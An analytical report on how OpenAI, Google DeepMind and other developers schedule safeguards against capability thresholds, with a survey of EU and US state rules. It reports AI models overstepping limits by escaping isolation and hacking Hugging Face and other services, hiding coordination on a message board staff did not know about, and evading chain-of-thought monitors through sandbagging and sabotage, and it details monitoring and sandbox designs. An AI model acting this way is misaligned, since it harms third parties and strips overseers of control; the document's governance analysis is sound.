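The first version of the framework, from December 2023, relied much more on looking ahead. OpenAI wrote that many safeguards against High and Critical risks, such as hardening security, "require adequate lead time to implement". It planned an internal "preparedness roadmap" based on research into how dangerous abilities grow with scale. Its Preparedness team would send executives and the board monthly reports that included forecasts of changes in risk. The team would also test models whenever effective compute had more than doubled. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles in just under four months.

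In OpenAI's fictional example about cyberattack, the team discovers a much better way of prompting a model, updates its estimates, and projects that a model now in training will reach Critical within six months. The chief executive accepts the forecast. Based on the forecast alone, OpenAI stops training that model until safeguards can bring the risk down to High. It also strengthens its security against the new attackers that such a model would attract.

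In the April 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the roadmap, the monthly reports and the test at every doubling. It kept some forecasting, saying it would begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold and would treat a model forecast to reach Critical with extreme caution. But it tied most testing to releases, with earlier tests during training only if its forecasts justified them. OpenAI explained that new reasoning methods could add abilities without as much training, so it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up.

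Some changes made the policy stricter. Under the 2023 version, a model reached the Critical level for cyberattack if it could exploit flaws across "all software projects", which perhaps no model would ever do. The 2025 version requires this only for many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI also gave more attention to models that misbehave inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 online critique, welcomed this but called the proposed safeguards against misaligned models inadequate.

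OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for showing that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The critique's other objection was that the framework did not say how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so it was not much of a commitment. Auditors have the same problem, because a safeguard has no clear completion date if nobody has said how good it must be.

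It is also unclear who does the forecasting now. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI said the team remained.

### Biology and the first cyber threshold

OpenAI has now passed three of these thresholds in public.

| Threshold | Public warning | First model treated as reaching it | When safeguards were working |
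|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | June 2025 | July 2025 | Misuse limits at launch, with flaws that testers found |
| High, cyberattack | December 2025 | February 2026 | Misuse limits at launch; wider internal monitoring by August 2026 |
| Critical, cyberattack | 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | Misuse limits at release on 3 September; work on isolation continued into the autumn |

None of the warnings included both a forecast date for the ability and a completion date for the safeguards, so nobody can calculate the planned gap between the two. OpenAI gave the public about one month's notice of the first threshold, two months' notice of the second and none of the third.

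In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology and set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. The next month it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High without definite proof that it had reached that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes this as the company's practice when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

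The misuse limits were running when customers got access, so the actual lag for the public was zero, but the limits still needed repairs. British government researchers who attacked OpenAI's safeguards sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws, according to OpenAI. The researchers had also found universal jailbreaks that got past its monitoring. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers.

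A month would be a very short time to build classifiers, but OpenAI may have started long before its public warning in June 2025. Outsiders can't know how much lead time it allowed itself unless it publishes the start dates.

The second warning came on 10 December 2025, when Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. It was training them to handle harmful requests safely and setting up an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. ITPro added that OpenAI would hire outside testers and create a system of trusted partners. The company released its first High cyber model in February 2026. According to Claw Times, a pilot programme also began that month to give vetted defenders access to more permissive models.

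OpenAI had therefore been planning its protections against misuse by customers for at least two months, and it strengthened them with each later launch. Its protections against its own models were less complete.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

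The models also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). For months beforehand, agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board that staff did not know about. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened.

This was five months after OpenAI released its first High cyber model. By then, the framework required safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, along with round-the-clock staff who could quickly detect and respond to security incidents. OpenAI could argue that a test is not large-scale internal use, but a week is a long time to miss a break-in when the framework required rapid detection.

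OpenAI had mainly monitored its internal products and largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every test or training run in which a model could use tools. On 18 August it announced that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The actual lag for this internal safeguard, counted from February, was about six months.

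OpenAI later tested the safeguards that were in place for customers in July and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate technology but had not used it in its own tests. Anthropic had a similar problem when its classifiers did not cover its contractors. The missing step was to extend a finished safeguard to every place where people ran the model, which probably takes much less time than inventing a new one.

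The incident also followed a warning from inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, described a model trained to work for long periods. In limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and improved the model's alignment.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

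| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Halted some research work after the Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra |
| 18 August | Described a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

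Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. In early August, OpenAI ran new tests on Astra and found a large advance in its programming and cyberattack abilities. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

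OpenAI also announced immediate measures. Staff had to stop any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, and strengthened protection of the model's weights. It planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier lab to publicly slow a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

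OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other Astra projects could not resume until staff had moved them to more secure systems, with safety and alignment projects given priority. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

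By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence about the threshold, published in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched Astra break through the defences of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

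Two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released the model. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned a wider programme for defenders later. Most customers got a version with stronger refusals and monitoring. When OpenAI tested attempts to jailbreak Astra for cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests it didn't refuse would still have to get past OpenAI's classifiers, and the company also reviewed activity afterwards.

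Forlini reports that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing at Critical, but judging by the published order of events, the Hugging Face incident was at least as important a reason for the pause. OpenAI says it paused the training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its systems. Before the company reached its conclusion about Astra, staff had already told a security conference that they were slowing down tests to improve security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A spokesperson similarly told Fortune that Astra was released late because everything had stopped after the Hugging Face incident and the company then took extra time on safety.

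OpenAI also told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Altman gave the journalist Alex Heath another reason, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi). All three causes probably contributed. The restrictions OpenAI announced on 7 August are the clearest effects of the threshold itself, because OpenAI tied them to the finding about Astra.

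### Isolation, monitoring and their cost

After the incident, OpenAI cut off research models that could run code or reach the internet through their tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each project before letting it resume. It also started putting risky work in stronger sandboxes, which are sealed environments for untrusted programs. It began separating these sandboxes from the internet and other internal networks, so that an attacker who broke through one barrier would still face another.

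The new monitoring starts with detectors that use little computing power and check a model's internal activity for every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detected a problem.

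OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored (inference). This is much less than 20% of the company's total computing power. If monitored inference used 30% of a lab's computing power, monitoring would add another 6%. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly on to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

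Experts told Forlini that the computing power needed to investigate the hack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Without figures for the engineers' time and the delayed products, a competitor can't use OpenAI's experience to budget for its own pause.

Chain-of-thought monitoring may also become less useful as models improve. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules without being told to. In one set of tests based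 on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did.

These results make Astra look safer under normal conditions, but a monitoring safeguard that worked on Sol caught less of what Astra did when it was trying to hide. Any schedule for the next model therefore has to include time to test the monitors again and perhaps replace them.

Work on isolation continued after the release. On 23 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI first said Astra might be Critical, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment for training and testing. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the environment, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

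On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a broader account. Training now took place offline and stopped automatically if monitors detected that a model had got online anyway. Staff could also halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Automatic stops are a substantial improvement on a process that could take an hour, although the 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide to act.

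### Did the framework work?

The case for the framework is that OpenAI stopped valuable work despite heavy commercial pressure. It acted on a danger it could not rule out and announced it within a day. It held back its largest training run for weeks and limited who could use the model's most dangerous abilities. Forlini describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety. An agreed definition of Critical must have made it easier for staff to argue for these steps.

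But OpenAI built much of the protection after the dangerous ability appeared. In 2023 it had promised to have enough safeguards in place "by the time we reach that risk level in our capability development". By April 2025 it had replaced this with a promise to halt until it had specified the safeguards, and it expected to update the framework first. It did not update the framework, and it continued some training of Astra.

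OpenAI could reply that it had specified the safeguards and was free to continue, because it set out stricter controls on the same day it found that Astra might be Critical and allowed only work that met them. This reading is plausible, but it makes the rule very weak, since a company can write a list of controls in a day. Outsiders also can't check whether those controls meet a Critical standard, because OpenAI has not published one. The May 2026 governance framework only repeats the definition of Critical cyber capability under another name and lists general protections, such as encryption and restricted access, without specifying which ones that level requires.

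The Critical rule is meant to protect a model during development, but OpenAI found that Astra was Critical less than a month before releasing it, so most of the training had probably already happened under weaker controls. The weights may have been Critical for some time before anyone knew, and a thief could then have stolen a more dangerous model than OpenAI thought it had. More frequent tests during training, as in the 2023 version, might have caught this sooner.

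OpenAI had enough time to prepare. It released its first High cyber model in February 2026, six months before the finding about Astra, the same warning period as in its 2023 example. Its hardening during the pause took two weeks, and it described its new offline environment eleven weeks after the finding. If engineers had begun that work at the end of February and needed eleven weeks, they would have finished in mid-May, two months before the Hugging Face incident.

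This comparison makes an early start look somewhat better than it would have been. Security had priority over research in August, and getting the same engineers might have taken much longer in an ordinary month. OpenAI also used its newest models, which did not exist in February, to find weaknesses in the isolation. Even so, OpenAI would not have needed an emergency or a better model to monitor its own tests with safeguards it already gave customers.

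The framework therefore worked better for triggering safeguards than for scheduling them. It helped OpenAI slow down and protect the public before the release. But it did not get the isolation or the internal monitoring built in time, and a serious break-in occurred while they were incomplete. A lab can tolerate such a delay when the missing safeguard takes weeks to build and the danger is still inside its own systems. It would be in a much worse position if it needed a new building, or if someone had already stolen the weights.

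### The missing update and the next threshold

OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover the new safeguards in both training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It offered initial guidelines and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn them into rules.

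OpenAI gave no date for the new version of its framework, and by early December, almost four months after promising it, had not published one. Its statements in October and November describe what it was doing at the time, in some respects in more detail than the framework ever did. But they do not commit the company to continuing those practices, and OpenAI has still not published the standard that its next Critical model will have to meet.

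The same gap remains for Critical self-improvement, the threshold closest to OpenAI's forecasts of automated research. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that by the time a model reached High in self-improvement, the company would need to have made "significant progress" on the large investments in safety research, operations and security required for Critical. This creates a safety margin by treating the lower threshold as a warning. But OpenAI did not say what the investments were, how much progress would count as significant or when the investments had to be finished.

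Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks contains a dated security plan. The one from May 2026 mainly describes how the company complies with new laws, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In October the company promised to "soon" publish proposals on pacing the whole industry, but gave no date. It may have an internal roadmap like the one it planned in 2023, but outsiders can't compare it with the forecasts.

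In early December 2026, OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was about fifteen months away. That is enough time to extend monitoring or improve classifiers, but not to build an isolated data centre that takes two years. If work had only just begun, the data centre would be ready in December 2028, nine months late. If the new researcher were Critical, OpenAI's present rule would require the company to halt development until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI wrote its first list of controls in a day in August, but a secure building would take much longer. For the safeguards to be in place before development resumed, the halt would have to last until the building was finished.

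## Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for every critical capability threshold in its framework, including the one for automated research, but gives no date for reaching any of these levels. OpenAI has published no recommended security level for its Critical models, and most other developers have published less than Google DeepMind.

### Critical levels and early warnings

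Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then determine the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. The version of the framework published on 17 April 2026 has five of these levels.

| Critical level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | SL2+ |
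| Cyberattack | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | SL2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ |
| Research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 |
| Research automation | Replace any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | SL4 |

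The company weighs protection against "costs to innovation". It recommends no higher than SL2+ for cyberattack capabilities, partly because defenders could automate too. For research acceleration, it recommends SL3 because it expects the speed-up to come from whole systems built into people's work, so a thief with only the weights would gain less. It recommends SL4 for research automation because a thief with enough computers could quickly develop far more dangerous models.

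A model reaches the acceleration threshold only after Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially. If Google waited until then to start work on SL3, it would be building the security just as its models were improving fastest.

To avoid such delays, the company sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. Google DeepMind (2024) promised when it introduced its framework to run early-warning tests often enough to "have notice before that threshold is reached". If a model passes an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If they think the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when a test has proved too easy, but a company could also do it to avoid acting on a warning, so outsiders need to see the reasons.

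The alerts may give only a short warning. An alert means that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind carries out these assessments before it first releases a new frontier model, and again if a later version is materially more capable. The framework no longer includes the fixed testing interval that the company planned in 2024. The Gemini models that set off alerts between April 2025 and February 2026 came out three or four months apart. A lab could retrain a classifier in that time, but it could not tighten security across a whole company or build a secure data centre.

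Google DeepMind says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. Waiting works for filters, since attackers change their methods quickly, but it would be far too late for SL4 security, which takes years to build.

### The April 2026 version

The April version added two tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight so well that, without extra safeguards, Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Staff then periodically assess the risk, including from using the model inside the company, and add safeguards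 such as monitoring its chain of thought if they find the risk unacceptable.

Tracked levels concern harm that the present model could do, while an alert is a warning about later models. Tracked levels should bring some safeguards forward. But neither tracked level has a recommended security level, so the company only has to judge that its security is adequate.

The other main change was to security. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had introduced recommended security levels for its thresholds, with SL2 for misuse. The new standard, SL2+, adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks and a round-the-clock search for intruders.

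These are examples of what SL2+ may include, so two auditors could disagree about whether a company had reached it. Measures to stop one employee from acting alone appear only in Google DeepMind's description of SL3. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections already require a second person to approve access to the weights.

A member of GovAI reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and considered both changes improvements. The reviewer found the stealth threshold vague and wanted a clearer line between significant and severe harm. The reviewer also criticized the governance section for not identifying who can block a release or explaining what happens when internal teams disagree. Scheduling depends on someone having the authority to hold back a launch when a safeguard is late.

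### The alerts so far

| Date of release or report | Model | Alert | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyberattack | Safeguards and more frequent tests |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyberattack and weapons | Extra misuse limits while staff investigated |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Cyberattack | Safeguards continued |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyberattack | Safeguards continued |

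The public could not have known about the first alert when it happened. On 2 April 2025 a Google spokesperson promised more safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company had already released. Fortune (2025) reported a week later that Google had still not published a model card, the document where it reports such results.

The cyberattack alert has lasted much longer than one testing cycle. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each. Google had expected its models to outgrow this test, so it worked with an outside organisation to create 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish.

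Google therefore had a new test ready when the old one stopped being useful, which Anthropic did not always manage with its research tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks Google's own document. On 26 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most capable models at the time, had not reached any tracked or critical level.

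The first cyberattack alert came at least sixteen months before any critical level was reached. Anthropic has allowed roughly that long to harden its whole company, so an alert can give a lab enough time for substantial security work if the lab uses it. But Google DeepMind changed its definitions in September 2025, which may account for some of those months.

That change matters more for the weapons alert. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to set off the alert, and that staff needed more time to decide whether it had reached the critical level. In the meantime, Google released the model with extra safeguards. By November, it had concluded from its analysis that the model had not reached that level.

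In August, a model reached the critical level if it gave significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increased a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties. The September version instead refers to the additional harm Google would expect in particular scenarios. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest controls. Under the new wording, Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger even the alert, although it was newer than Deep Think and did better on some biology tests.

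Google had some evidence for its new assessment. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it offered people with few resources little beyond what they could find online. But because the model and the definition both changed, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. Google kept its weapons safeguards running anyway, which reduces the harm if the new threshold is too lenient.

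### A faster series of releases

In late 2026 Google began releasing powerful models much closer together. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model of that name on 30 September. Google first gave access to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). It opened Argon to everyone on 13 October, which gave the defenders about two weeks' head start.

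Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The finding is consistent with the steady rise in the company's internal capability index.

*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a stronger model, with what the company called state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities, fifteen days after Argon's general release. At that pace, an alert from one model leaves a lab almost no time to build new safeguards for the next. The lab can reuse safeguards it has finished, but it has to start work on any new ones before the earlier model comes out.

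### The four-part audit

Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it intended to forecast when its models would reach its thresholds. Its April 2026 framework contains no forecast dates. Passing an alert threshold means only that a model may reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future".

The framework sets no completion dates for SL2+, SL3 or SL4. The levels are recommendations for the whole field, and the company aligns them with RAND's goals and principles but does not commit to RAND's concrete measures.

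**Current security level.** In August 2025, Google stated that its security was already aligned with SL2, the level its framework then required for the weapons threshold. The November report on Gemini 3 Pro lists kinds of protection, such as access management and physical security, but gives no RAND level. The April framework says the company's security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum, but doesn't specify a current level. None of these documents establishes whether SL2+ is in place.

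If a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind will consider further development or release acceptable only if the weights have the recommended security or the company decides that its security is otherwise adequate. It may decide this because its security matches what rivals give similar models, or because it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The company must also limit misuse enough to bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model, but not before it develops the model further.

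Under the written rules, then, weak security could stop development, but the exceptions are so broad that an outsider could not predict when it would.

These answers are not enough to calculate a planned gap. Demis Hassabis's date of 2029 for AGI allows a rough illustration, although it is not tied to a threshold. If a Google model could automate research in January 2029 and the company wanted an isolated data centre by then, a lead time of two to five years would mean starting between January 2024 and January 2027. Even with the shortest lead time, Google would have about a month left to start.

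### Whether one company should go first

Google DeepMind believes its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole frontier AI field applies them. It emphasizes this most for SL4, which it says the field must take on together.

The reason is the collective action problem that Anthropic also describes. If Google adopts SL4 while rivals with equally capable models stay at SL2, a spy can steal from one of them instead, and Google will have slowed its own research for little public benefit.

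The reply is that somebody has to begin early because the work takes so long. Suppose the companies agree in January 2028 to adopt SL4, and each needs three years to build it. If they all wait for the agreement, they finish in January 2031. If one starts in January 2027, it finishes in January 2030. Its designs and experienced suppliers might save the others a year, in which case they would finish then too.

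Starting early also doesn't have to impose the full burden. A company can prepare the buildings, staff and hardware first, then wait for its rivals before putting its daily research under SL4 restrictions. Google DeepMind's argument is therefore a stronger reason to avoid operating at SL4 alone than to avoid preparing for it.

Google is also unusually well placed to prepare. It trained Deep Think on Tensor Processing Units, AI chips that it designs, so it can choose many of the hardware protections that most labs must persuade a supplier to include.

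Preparation still costs money that rivals could spend on training. But if each company sets its security by what its rivals do, as Google DeepMind's exception allows, they can all stay at a low level without breaking their own policies. Google could break this deadlock by publishing a start date for the slowest SL4 work. This would show rivals that it was preparing, without committing it to be the only company working under SL4 restrictions.

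### What other developers have published

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* all appeared in February 2025. The table also includes a Chinese framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. Companies revise these policies, so the answers in the table apply to the versions dated here.

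| Developer and version | Forecast date | Completion date for security | Security now in place | If a model is too dangerous for its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | None | None | SL2 as of August 2025 | Not acceptable, with wide exceptions |
| Meta, February 2025 | None | None | No RAND level | No release at "high" risk; development stops at "critical" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | None | None | No RAND level | Pause development and deployment |
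| Amazon, February 2025 | None | None | Lists controls but no RAND level | No deployment |
| xAI, August 2025 | None | None | Enough, in its view, to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state | No deployment if the model answers too many restricted questions |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | None | None | No RAND level | Suspend deployment, development or both |

The consequences in the last column vary most. Microsoft and Meta both describe conditions for stopping development, which is stricter than Amazon's promise not to deploy. But each consequence takes effect only when triggered, and none specifies when staff should begin work. None of the developers has published the dates that would let an outsider check whether they began in time.

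Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to Google DeepMind's method. It defines "red lines" that models must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. As with Google's alerts, the warning is useful for scheduling only if the safeguards can be built in less time than models take to get from the yellow line to the red line.

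xAI did once set itself a deadline, though for a document. In February 2025 it published a draft policy and planned to release a revised version within three months. The revision came out on 20 August, more than three months late. xAI has since adopted a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes tests under it for weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. A company that finishes its policy late also has less time to build whatever the policy requires.

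DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, was not among the twelve companies with frameworks that METR counted in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison from July, listed no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1 model. It rated the level of detail for these dangers as high for Anthropic and moderate for Google DeepMind. When a developer publishes neither thresholds nor tests, outsiders have no date from which to measure a delay.

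DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, as Meta did with its Llama models, so all the safeguards have to be adequate on the day of release. Once anyone can download a model, protecting its weights is pointless, and the developer can't add filters that users can't remove or correct a mistake by recalling the model.

### Independent scores

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is the most detailed scoring of these policies. It grades all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

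The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve policies on each criterion would score 52%. Companies could therefore improve considerably by copying one another, but nearly half the marks are for things no company's framework fully provides. The most common gaps were numerical limits on acceptable risk, thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

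SaferAI, a French non-profit, had published ratings of individual companies in July 2025.

| Company | SaferAI rating, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| Meta | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| xAI | 18% |

SaferAI's ratings are now a poor guide to how the companies rank. Since they were published, Google DeepMind has issued two new versions of its safety framework, and Anthropic has dropped its pause commitment. The low scores across the industry are more informative than the differences of a few points between companies ranked next to each other.

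The scores also measure companies' written policies rather than the safeguards they have built, so Meta's slightly higher score than Google DeepMind's doesn't mean its model weights were safer. A company could write an excellent policy and still start work on its safeguards two years too late. To judge timing, scorers would also need dates for each safeguard, which companies could report with their capability test results.

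## Laws and outside reviewers that can hold a lab to a schedule

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires a capability forecast but no completion dates for safeguards. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, but their main requirements include neither forecasts nor completion dates.

| Instrument | Applies from | Capability forecast | Completion dates for safeguards | Outside check |
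|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models | Required | Not required | EU officials see unredacted frameworks |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Not a main duty | Not a main duty | The state can fine companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not a main duty | Not a main duty | The state can fine companies |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Not a main duty | Not a main duty | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

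### The European code

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although it is not conclusive proof. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security duties. For each major danger, a company defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability much like capability thresholds. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. In its framework, the company must give "estimates of timelines" for when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

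The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This requires more than Anthropic's "as soon as early 2027", which has no probability attached. An official with a full distribution could work out the latest safe date to start work on any safeguard whose lead time was known.

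The code is weaker on the safeguards themselves. A framework has to describe, at a high level, what the company "would need to implement once each systemic risk tier is reached". This is a trigger with no completion date. Some other duties do look ahead:

- The company names the attackers its security should stop, taking into account the expected abilities of its models as well as their current ones.
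- If a risk is likely to become unacceptable soon, the company must deal with it before proceeding.
- Before releasing a model, the company reports how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and which new safeguards it intends to add.
- At least once a year, it checks whether its framework will still be adequate for the following twelve months.

These horizons are long enough for developing classifiers but too short for constructing secure buildings. Suppose a company expects to reach the next tier in 30 months and needs a data centre that takes 36 months to build. Its planned gap is six months, but a plan covering only the next six months might never mention the building. An official who knew the lead time could spot the problem by comparing the forecast with the list of safeguards. A completion date beside each safeguard would make it obvious to everyone who read the framework.

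Officials at the European AI Office could make this comparison. Companies must give the office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of approving them, and must keep records of key safety decisions to provide on request. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. But the code treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a company could probably revise a forecast or a security plan without breaking any rule.

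Companies publish summaries of their frameworks where these are needed to manage the risks, but they can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Regulators in Brussels may therefore have a signatory's forecast that the public cannot see.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Before releasing a model, a developer publishes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the news site TensorFeed. That maximum equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

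California's law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check what the companies claim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains this approach as a response to two risks: acting too early may lock in bad rules, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

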